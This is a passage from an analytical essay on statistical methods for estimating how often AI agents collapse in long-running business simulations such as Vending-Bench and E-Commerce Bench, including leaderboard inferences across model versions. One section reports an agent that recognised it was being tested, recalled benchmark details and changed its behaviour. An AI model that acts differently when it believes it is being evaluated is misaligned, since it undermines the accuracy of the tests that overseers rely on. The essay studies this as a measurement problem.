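Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 data points, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer points they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also failed. It can't help when no run has collapsed, because resampling five clean runs always produces five clean runs.

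Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian calculation combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each collapse rate was before the runs. If one of five runs collapses, the Wilson interval for the collapse rate is 4 to 62 per cent. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, at 0.5 to 72 per cent, because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples.

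The Bayesian calculation can also compare two models directly. If every collapse rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible beforehand, two bankruptcies in five runs against none in five imply a 91 per cent chance that GPT-5.5 has the higher rate. This sounds far more decisive than the p-value of 0.44 from Fisher's test. But it is only a reason to run more tests, because it leaves a one in eleven chance that the newer model is worse and depends on a prior that treats a 90 per cent collapse rate as being as likely as a 1 per cent rate.

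### Fixing the rules before the first run

The easiest improvement is to define a collapse before looking at any results. In Fan and colleagues' simulator, a shop goes bankrupt when its bank balance has been negative on ten mornings in a row. Of 90 runs, 17 had at least one negative morning and 10 went bankrupt, so the failure rate is 19 or 11 per cent depending on the definition. One run by Claude Opus 4.6 had fifteen scattered overdrafts and survived, so a researcher who chose the definition after seeing the results could decide whether that run counted as a collapse.

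Testers also need a rule for when to stop running the model. Suppose a model collapses in 20 per cent of runs, and someone tests it in batches of five and publishes the first batch without a collapse. They have a 70 per cent chance of finding such a batch within three tries. Setting the stopping rule in advance avoids this kind of selection. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending data collection when the Bayesian interval becomes narrower than a preset width.

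A definition fixed in advance can miss new kinds of failure. If it covers only insolvency, an agent that stays solvent but spends the year writing to the FBI counts as a success. It therefore makes sense to keep the original definition for the main count and list any unexpected breakdowns separately.

### More runs or more worlds

A seed is the number that fixes a simulator's random events, such as demand and delivery times. Runs with the same seed differ only because of the agent's choices and anything else the seed doesn't control. Fan and colleagues ran each model five times with one seed. More runs with that seed would give a more precise collapse rate for it, but they couldn't show how the model would do in a year with different events.

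The imaginary vending machines described earlier have a yearly collapse rate of 0 per cent in easy locations and 40 per cent in hard ones, or 20 per cent overall. Thirty runs in an easy location would produce no collapses, which would seem to put the overall rate below 9.5 per cent, less than half its true value. Five runs in one randomly chosen location would produce no collapses 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for one run in each of five randomly chosen locations.

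Runs in the same world provide less information the more their results resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two runs in one world and m is the number of runs per world, then n runs give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. In this example ρ is 0.25, so 30 runs in 30 worlds count as 30 independent runs, two runs in each of 15 worlds count as 24, five in each of 6 worlds count as 15, and all 30 in one world count as fewer than 4.

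Miller describes the same problem with ordinary question-and-answer tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times larger when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Repeating each question also helps only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

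Repeated runs in one world still help show whether its failures come from the world or from chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each tested combination on a single coding task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. It uses only a few attempts at each task to estimate how much success rates vary between tasks, then calculates pass^k from that variation.

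### Shared seeds

If two models face the same worlds, generated from the same random seeds, neither gets an advantage from an easy year. Bracciale and colleagues used this design to compare two ways for an agent to change a network's settings. The agent either typed raw commands or filled in a structured request that software then carried out. It failed on all six seeds with raw commands and succeeded on all six with structured requests.

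They analysed the result with McNemar's test, which excludes the seeds where both versions did equally well and checks whether the rest favour one version more than coin tosses would. If all six remaining seeds favour the same version, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.03. For five out of five it is 0.06, so an experiment with only five shared seeds can't get below the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however large the difference. Fisher's test would have given 0.002 for the same six-to-nothing result.

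Pairing the models by seed helps when there are more seeds and some worlds are harder than others for both models. Miller calculates that if two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question removes a third of the variance. If collapses come mainly from the models' own random choices, sharing seeds removes very little variance.

Two agents given the same seed may also face different events. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an agent that makes a single extra search can change every later event. Tying each event to a date and giving it its own random number prevents this. Suppliers played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, are harder to control, because they may still make different offers to agents with the same seed. Fan and colleagues set each supplier's prices with fixed rules and use a language model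 only to put those prices into words.

### Counting days instead of runs

Another way to estimate a collapse rate is to count the total days agents have operated. With no collapses in T days, the 95 per cent upper limit on the daily hazard rate is about 3/T. Five years without a collapse total 1,825 days, so the limit is 0.16 per cent per day, or again 45 per cent over a year. Counting days therefore adds nothing when all runs are equally long and none collapses. It helps when runs differ in length or an outage cuts one short, because a run that stopped on day 100 still contributes 100 days.

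Sixty month-long runs cost about the same as five year-long ones and give sixty chances instead of five to find an early collapse, but they would miss any collapse that begins after the first month. The total number of days is a fair summary only if the risk of collapse stays constant throughout a run.

A constant daily hazard fits GPT-5.5's results poorly. Two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, and the other three completed the year. Dividing two collapses by 1,129 days gives a hazard of about 0.18 per cent per day, but both happened within the first 124 days of combined operation and none in the remaining 1,005. Reporting the early and late periods separately shows this difference.

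Agents also differ in how many turns they take per simulated day. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 took 432 turns on average to finish the year and Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. If every turn carries the same risk of a false belief or invalid command, Gemini faced about six times as much risk per simulated day. Recording turns as well as days makes it possible to check the risk per turn and per day.

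### Borrowing evidence from related models

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats each AI model's collapse rate as one draw from a distribution that describes the whole group. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) explains the common version for success rates, in which the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. A model with k collapses in n runs then has an estimated collapse rate of (a + k)/(a + b + n), as if the group had contributed a + b extra runs, of which a collapsed.

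If the group's record is counted as ten extra runs with one collapse, a model with no collapses in five runs gets an estimated collapse rate of 7 per cent rather than 0, and a model with two collapses in five gets 20 per cent rather than 40. The upper limit for the model with no collapses falls from 45 to 19 per cent. All of this extra certainty comes from assuming that the model resembles the others.

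That assumption is awkward here because the aim is to find out whether newer models differ from older ones. The calculation pulls their estimates closer together, which could hide a real improvement or a new weakness. Adding a term for release date or model generation reduces the problem, but with only a handful of models, the estimate of that term would be very uncertain.

Pooling results across models may also help only a little. In Fan and colleagues' tests, four of the 18 models accounted for all ten bankruptcies, and one of those four went bankrupt four times. Because the models differ so much, a simple fit to these counts gives the group average only as much weight as 1.4 extra runs. The estimated bankruptcy rate for a model that went bankrupt in two of five runs then falls only from 40 to 34 per cent.

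Comparisons between generations can be combined even if collapse rates differ between developers. Suppose three developers each have an older model with two collapses in five runs and a successor with none in five. Each comparison alone is weak evidence. But if each successor were as prone to collapse as its predecessor, the probability that all six collapses would fall on the older models is (2/9)^3, or 1.1 per cent. This is decent evidence that the newer models as a group collapse less often, provided that the researcher chose the pairs before seeing the results.

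### Signs of trouble before a collapse

Near misses are more common than collapses, so a few runs contain more information about them. A simulator can record the longest period without sales, the number of mornings when the account was overdrawn and the share of commands that the harness couldn't read. *MerchantBench* divides the year into scheduled decision periods and measures inactivity by finding the 30-day stretch in which the agent most often went through a period without using a tool. In Mittal's tests, 21 per cent of runs contained a reply that the harness couldn't interpret as a valid action, and the share rose with task length.

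The chance of collapse equals the chance of a warning sign times the chance of collapse after it, plus the chance of collapse without any sign. An overdraft is one warning sign, and in Fan and colleagues' data, 10 of the 17 runs that became overdrawn went bankrupt. A new model that became overdrawn half as often would go bankrupt half as often only if it recovered from the same share of overdrafts. A model that tries bolder strategies might have more overdrafts but fewer bankruptcies.

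Some plausible warning signs of failure are weak. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty during long research tasks predicts failure. It measured how often a failed run showed more uncertainty than a successful one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The agent's stated confidence scored 85 per cent at the end of the task, but no signal scored above 60 per cent at the halfway point. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so early doubts had little to do with the final result.

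A warning sign can also seem to predict failure better than it does if it mainly detects hard worlds. To avoid this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. This is another reason to repeat a few worlds in a business simulator.

### Restarting from a run in trouble

Importance splitting uses more of the budget on runs already close to failure. The researcher chooses a series of stages on the way to a collapse, saves the complete state of each run that reaches the first stage, and starts many branches from there. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) gives the basic formula, in which the chance of the rare event is the product of the chances of getting from each stage to the next.

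Suppose 6 of 30 runs go ten days without a sale. Researchers then start 30 new runs from the points those 6 had reached, and 6 of the new runs reach thirty days without a sale. They start another 30 from those later points, and 6 never sell anything again. The estimated collapse rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. This method takes 90 runs, most of them shorter than a year, whereas 90 ordinary runs would contain fewer than one such collapse on average.

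In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted a related method to text written by a language model. At several points, they use a warning signal to group unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. They copy responses in rare but promising groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, so a poor warning signal makes the method inefficient but not biased. They tested the method on single responses, such as toxic stories, rather than year-long runs.

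For a business agent, the saved state must include the simulator, the agent's context window and its notes, and later random events must differ between branches. If only two runs reach the first stage, thirty branches from them share just two histories, so the estimate is much less certain than one from thirty independent runs. The stages can also miss a route to collapse. For example, stages based on long periods without sales would detect an agent that has given up, but not one that sells briskly at a loss.

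Writing a troubled state by hand is easier than waiting for one, but it requires another assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that start an agent at different steps of a dangerous task to see whether it could complete those steps. Applying the results to real use requires assuming that the agent is no more likely to succeed from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which the tests don't check. An agent given an invented history of ten bad days may likewise react differently from one that caused ten bad days itself.

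It also matters whether a partial recovery undoes the earlier damage. In one example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a task has four steps and the agent fails ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough to put the chance of completing the task below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record is enough for only 10 attempts. Business failures can follow either pattern. A single morning in credit resets Fan and colleagues' count of overdrawn days to zero, but it doesn't recover money spent on stock that nobody buys.

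### Causing the problem on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a problem, such as a failed payment or a missing email, instead of waiting for it to happen. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies systems of several cooperating agents and compares runs that differ only in the fault, which separates its effect from other causes of failure. To make such tests realistic, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use a common standard for connecting models to tools. These faults can be permanent, brief or intermittent.

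For Vending-Bench, the obvious fault to test is a delivery that arrives later in the day than the agent expects, since this preceded many of the 2025 collapses. If an older model collapses in 12 of 30 such runs and a newer one in none, the newer model handles that problem better. To estimate an overall collapse rate, we also need to know how often the problem occurs. If it occurs in one year out of ten, the older model's 40 per cent collapse rate in these runs would add 4 percentage points to its yearly rate.

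These tests cover only the faults that somebody has thought of, and an agent can also collapse because of its own mistake when everything around it works. Unusually strong faults can also exaggerate differences. Bracciale and colleagues deliberately set their fault rate above realistic levels, and structured requests succeeded in 4 of 4 runs and raw commands in 0 of 4. They note that the faults also made it harder for the agent with raw commands to observe the network, so the form of the commands doesn't explain the whole gap.

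Importance sampling is a more formal version of the same idea. It makes risky situations more common in the test, then gives each one less weight in the result. For harmful answers to single prompts, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 1,000 samples to get estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the test rarely samples one route to failure, a single case with an enormous weight can dominate the estimate. This would be hard to notice with 30 runs.

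### Extrapolating from the worst runs

Another approach is to predict rare failures from the pattern among milder ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt in a test set, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores, and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored higher. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

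When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and because it relies on ten data points, it is sensitive to which prompts the test happens to include.

A year-long run in a business simulator doesn't come with a measured probability of collapse, so the researcher would need a substitute, such as the longest period without sales. If 10 of 30 runs had a gap of more than five days and 3 had one of more than ten, a straight-line extrapolation would predict a gap of more than twenty days in about 1 per cent of runs. But an agent that believes its business has closed will not resume selling after a few days, so collapses may form a separate group with far longer gaps, which researchers can't predict from ordinary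 bad weeks. The ten worst runs would also be a third of the sample, which is too large a share to represent the tail.

### A protocol for about 30 runs

Suppose a researcher can run at most 30 simulated years and wants to know whether a new model collapses less often than its predecessor. Here is one reasonable plan.

1. Before the first run, fix the harness, the model settings, the run length and the statistical tests. Count a run as a collapse if it becomes insolvent, stalls before the end of the year, or contains no orders, restocking or sales in its last 30 days.
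2. Choose 12 seeds at random and run each model once in each of the 12 worlds for a full year. This uses 24 of the 30 runs. Repeat a run only after a technical failure outside the agent and the simulator.
3. For every run, record the date of any collapse, the number of turns, the longest period without sales and the number of invalid commands.
4. Choose 18 new seeds, delay the first delivery in each world until after the agent expects it, and run both models for 60 days. These 36 short runs add up to 2,160 days, slightly less than six years.
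5. Publish every count, including unexpected failures that don't meet the definition, and analyse any later runs separately.

Fisher's test is suitable for the yearly collapses. It remains valid, though somewhat conservative, when difficult worlds make both models fail together. The table lists several possible results for the 12 full years.

| Collapses, older model | Collapses, newer model | Fisher's p | What follows |
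|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.04 | The newer model probably collapses less often; its rate is below 22% |
| 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 | The newer model's rate is below 22%, but an improvement is unproven |
| 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.37 | No clear difference |
| 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 | Each rate is below 22% and the average of the two is below 12% |

The plan has a 47 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the collapse rate from 40 to 2 per cent. Using all 30 full years for the main comparison, instead of setting some aside for the delayed-delivery tests, would raise this to 67 per cent. For a fall from 20 to 2 per cent, the chance is only about 6 per cent. Failing to find a clear difference would therefore be no reason to believe that the newer model is as fragile as the old one.

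The additional measurements could show more. If the newer model has a shorter longest gap in sales in 10 of the 12 worlds, a split at least this uneven would occur 4 per cent of the time if the models did not differ. In the delayed-delivery tests, collapses in 9 of 18 runs for the older model and 2 of 18 for the newer one would give a p-value of 0.03. These runs last 60 days, which is too short to use the yearly definition of collapse unchanged, so the researcher also has to define collapse for them beforehand, for example as no sales in the last 20 days. Either result would support an improvement in the behaviour it measures. But running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the researcher should name the comparison of yearly collapses as the main one.

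If the only question is whether the newer model is safe enough to leave unattended, it should get all 30 runs, each in a different world. Thirty runs without a collapse would put its yearly collapse rate below 9.5 per cent, for that harness and for worlds like the ones in the simulator. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take another 269 such runs.

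## Worst and average Vending-Bench runs by model generation

Andon Labs added models to the original Vending-Bench until it replaced the test in late 2025. The final leaderboard listed the lowest of each model's five runs beside the average. Here are six of the leading models in order of release.

| Model | Released | Lowest net worth as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 21% |
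| o3 | April 2025 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 86% |

The worst runs appear to have been catching up with the typical ones. The rank correlation between release date and this ratio is 0.83, and six models in random order would produce a correlation at least that high about 3 per cent of the time.

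But Gemini 1.5 Flash had a high ratio because it failed consistently, so the number of items sold is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. Several later models sold more than 1,000 items in theirs, about three times as many as the human player, which they could not have done if they had closed the business in the third week.

Selection explains some of the pattern, because the leaderboard listed only leading models, and a high average depends partly on the luck of avoiding a collapse in five runs. Suppose developers release ten equally good models that each collapse in 20 per cent of runs. On average, about three will complete five runs without a collapse, and those will lead the ranking. Someone who looks only at the top three has a 69 per cent chance of seeing no collapse.

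The worst runs also didn't improve with every release. The ratio fell from 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later, although Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and Opus is a larger one. GPT-5.1's worst run was also worse than GPT-5's.

Sonnet 4.5 stopped making sales, on average, 78 per cent of the way through a run. If this is a plain average of five percentages, at least two runs must have stopped selling early, because four complete runs alone would bring the average to 80 per cent. If exactly two did, their sales lasted an average of 45 per cent of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to make a profit in two of its five runs. The ratio therefore doubled between the two Sonnets without clear evidence that stalled runs had become rarer.

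### A harder test

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the original test's starting money and daily fee, and the rule on unpaid fees is almost unchanged. According to Andon Labs' page for Vending-Bench 2, the agent now runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with a limit of 2,000 in the original test. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time, but the agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens, more than twice as many as before, and that the agent has to pay $100 for every million tokens it writes.

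The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock does not add to it. The agent's instructions include this rule.

The longer calendar changes the final balance of a collapsed run. The agent that wrote to the FBI gave up around day 18 with $476. If it did the same in the new test and the days kept passing, the fee would use up its money by about day 256, and it would lose the business soon after. But an agent that gives up after saving more than $730 can pay the fee for the whole year, and its final balance may look like that of a mediocre but functioning business.

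Average balances have risen quickly, though not with every new version. The table gives them for several families of models, in order of release.

| Family | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5.1 $5,422; Fable 5.2 $9,628 |
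| Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |
| GLM | GLM-5.2 $8,314; GLM-5.3 $8,164 |

These figures come from Andon Labs' September leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Fable 5.2, from the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). 新智元 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place by mid-November with $16,484. Opus 5's $11,182 comes from this single-agent test, although Vending Times presented it as a result from the contest version.

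The best average is only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, so good runs could still become far more profitable.

### How bad the worst runs can have been

The new leaderboard ranks models by average and doesn't list the lowest run. It shows a ± figure beside each average but doesn't define it. The two most likely meanings are the standard deviation of the runs and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average. With five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, so if the ± is a standard error, the standard deviation of the runs is more than twice the figure shown.

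Both readings put a limit on how bad the worst run can have been, because one very low result among five would make the standard deviation large. For a given standard deviation s, the worst run is lowest when the other four are all equal. If those four lie d above the mean, the fifth lies 4d below it. The squared distances add up to 4d² + 16d² = 20d², and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives s² = 5d². Therefore:

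lowest possible result = mean − 4s/√5 ≈ mean − 1.79s

If the ± value is a standard error, s is √5 times that value, and the limit is the mean minus four times that value. The table shows both versions of the limit for the top ten models of September 2026.

| Model | Average | ± | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard deviation | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
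| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $13,593 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $7,436 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $8,824 | $6,213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $7,226 | $4,267 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $6,178 | $2,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $6,375 | $3,978 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $6,756 | $5,016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $5,572 | $2,550 |
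| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $5,116 | $2,140 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $6,676 | $5,851 |

On either reading, none of these fifty runs ended below $2,140. An agent that gave up in its first weeks would have finished with less than its starting $500, so none of them can have collapsed that way. This conclusion would still hold if the ± were half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, because single runs would then vary less than in the last column. In February 2025, by contrast, Backlund and Petersson reported that every model they tested had runs that derailed.

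The number of runs is somewhat uncertain because the leaderboard gives five per model, while the September post by Andon Labs describes six for the models it introduces. With six runs, the looser limit is the mean minus five times the ±, and the lowest value in the table would be $712, for Opus 5, which is still more than the agent started with.

Selection matters less here than it did on the old leaderboard. The new leaderboard covers 63 models, and a bankruptcy in one of five runs would lower a model's average by about a fifth. The first four models in the table could each have had one such run and still made the top ten, so their twenty runs without a bankruptcy are evidence of a low bankruptcy rate. If these models went bankrupt in 20 per cent of runs, they would complete twenty runs without a bankruptcy about 1 per cent of the time.

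Readers can also switch the leaderboard from arithmetic to geometric means and use the gap between the two to work out what the ± stands for. The geometric mean is lower, and the gap widens as the runs vary more. For Opus 5, the gap should be roughly $160 if the ± is a standard deviation and roughly $800 if it is a standard error.

### From one version to the next

The ± also sets an upper limit on the worst run. The worst of five runs must be at least s/√5 below the mean, and it is exactly that far below when four equal runs lie slightly below the mean and one lies far above it. GPT-5.6 Sol's worst run was therefore at most $9,021, while GPT-6 Astra's was at least $11,219, so the worst of five runs clearly improved within this family. Astra's worst run also beat the average of every other model in the table.

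The improvement is even larger for xAI's Grok models. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 over five runs. If balances can't go below zero, no run can have ended above $175, so the model lost most of its money every time. Grok 4.6 ended every run with at least $2,631. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other would be 2/252, or 0.8 per cent.

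Grok 4.3's average shows that a 2026 model could still fail in every run while models from other developers were earning thousands of dollars. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to whether it can survive the simulated year. The average doesn't show whether Grok 4.3's agents became confused or just made bad deals.

The Claude Opus results fit the less hopeful explanation better, because the worst runs probably became worse from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5. The average rose by only 2 per cent, while the ± rose by 77 per cent. If results follow a bell curve, the worst of five runs is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The expected worst run is then $9,563 for Opus 4.7 and $8,747 for Opus 5 if the ± is a standard deviation, or $7,866 and $5,736 if it is a standard error.

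But five runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were equally variable, their ± figures would still differ by at least this much, in either direction, 29 per cent of the time.

The $1,947 drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is similarly hard to interpret. If the ± is a standard deviation, the drop is about twice the standard error of Opus 5's average. If the ± is a standard error, the drop is slightly smaller than that error and could easily be chance. The $150 difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is too small to be meaningful.

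### Why Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, earned much less than Opus 4.7 and did worse than earlier Sonnet models. In his talk *Vending-Bench: Long-Horizon Agent Evals* (2026), Petersson said his team first suspected a fault in the benchmark because they had expected the newer model to do better.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes that the company had seen in much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. It also negotiated worse, accepting prices about twice as high, and often left the machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

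Most of this is bad management and doesn't meet the definition of a collapse, because the agent was still trying to run the business. But in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which lowers a five-run average by more than $1,800. Hardly any agent from early 2025 had $9,000 to spend on such a mistake. As agents earn more, a single misjudgement can cost more, even if misjudgements become rarer.

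Andon Labs then repeated the test at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before acting. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, which led to more than twice as many compactions. In a compaction, the harness shortens older history to make room for new messages. Andon Labs suspects that the frequent compactions caused the agent to remember less.

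This gives some support to forgetting as a cause of failure, which the 2025 comparison of dates could not rule out. But the test doesn't isolate forgetting, because the effort setting changes how the agent makes decisions as well as how much it remembers. The charge for tokens may also have affected the results. If it includes reasoning tokens, every extra million would reduce the final balance by $100.

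Petersson gave another explanation, based on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model and its tests. He said Anthropic had removed a part of the model's later training that was meant to develop business skills. This could explain why Opus 4.8 still trailed Opus 4.7 at High effort, where frequent compaction was less of a problem. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation, and both may be correct.

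If Petersson is right, reliability in this test depends partly on what a developer chooses to train for, so a new version can become less reliable while improving in other ways. An owner who has watched one version run a shop safely for a year would still have to test its replacement from the beginning.

### Agents that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the November ranking. According to 新智元, which relays a post by Andon Labs, the agent identified the run as a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulator calculates demand. When a supplier went out of business, the agent treated it as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution, and mentions weak memory as another problem.

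An agent that recognises the test could make the measured collapse rate too low or too high. If it expects scams, it may avoid some that would ruin it in a real business, which would lower the rate. It might also treat a genuine problem as part of the game and fail to respond, which would raise the rate. Generations are also harder to compare because newer models are more likely to have been trained on text about the benchmark, which was new to the models of early 2025.

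### Runs that stall late in the year

The limits calculated from the ± can't rule out collapses late in the year. The lowest possible result for GPT-6 Astra is $11,219, which would mean the other four runs averaged $16,589. If money came in evenly, an agent on course for $16,589 would have $11,219 after about 243 days. A final balance of $11,219 could therefore come from an agent that traded somewhat badly all year, which would not be a collapse, or from one that traded well but stopped selling at the end of August, which would be.

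Andon Labs offers some evidence against late stalls, writing that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no signs of declining performance. This is a general description and doesn't count individual runs. Steady tool use also doesn't guarantee useful work. Opus 4.8, for example, rewrote one document a hundred times.

Failed models are also missing from some charts. Andon Labs' comparison of Chinese and Western models includes only models that made a profit, so a model like Grok 4.3 would not appear. Such a chart can show how fast the best models improve but not how many models still fail.

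Counting collapses directly would be affordable with some models. Andon Labs says one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Showing that a model's collapse rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a collapse, which would cost about $6,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $47,800 with Astra. Andon Labs could also make its existing runs more informative by publishing each run's final balance and date of last sale.

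## Bankruptcies in simulated companies and shops

Several business simulators released in 2026 report how many runs went bankrupt, whereas readers of Vending-Bench 2 results have to infer the worst runs from an average. Bankruptcy counts miss any agent that gives up with money still in the bank.

### Fewer bankrupt shops

E-Commerce Bench, the online-shop simulator by Fan and colleagues, allows the most comparisons between a model and its successor. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four shops for 365 days. It chooses products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and ships orders. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers try to cheat it. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, including revenue the platform hasn't yet paid out but excluding unsold stock. Eighteen models each did five runs with the same tools, memory and context limit, so the harness doesn't explain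 the differences in their scores.

Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, all from older models in four families. The last column gives the number of runs with a negative bank balance on at least one morning. This number is calculated from the average and spread of each model's count of overdrawn mornings.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Average final assets | Runs overdrawn at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
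| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | ¥702,000 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | ¥1,431,000 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | ¥258,000 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 5 | ¥259,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 | ¥498,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | ¥130,000 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | ¥190,000 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 | ¥1,100 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 of 5 | ¥47,000 | 1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 of 5 | ¥165,000 | 1 |
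| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0 of 5 | ¥416,000 | 0 |

The drop in bankruptcies from Qwen3.5-Plus to Qwen3.6-Plus is just statistically significant by itself (p = 0.048). Bankruptcies also fell from the first model to the second in the GPT and Opus families, but those drops are too small to be significant individually. If the older and newer models in each of these three pairs were equally prone to bankruptcy, all eight bankruptcies would occur in the older models' runs only about 0.1 per cent of the time. This calculation excludes Gemini because Flash models are smaller than Pro models.

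Collapses can become rarer without average earnings changing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 earned almost exactly the same on average, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt twice, whereas Opus 4.7 never started a day overdrawn. Opus 4.6 made up for its bankruptcies with higher profits in its good years.

GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt less often than GPT-5.5 and also did better in its good runs. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average of the 18 models even though two of its five runs went bankrupt. Those two runs ended with roughly nothing, so the other three must have averaged about ¥1.2 million. Without the bankruptcies, GPT-5.5's average would have been about ¥470,000 higher, which would have closed nearly two thirds of the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest of the gap came from GPT-5.6 Sol's better results in runs that avoided bankruptcy.

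However, GPT-5.6 Sol was overdrawn at some point in three of its five runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5. It always recovered within the ten mornings that the rules allow. If a single overdrawn morning had ended the run, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the worse record, though it might have kept more cash under that rule.

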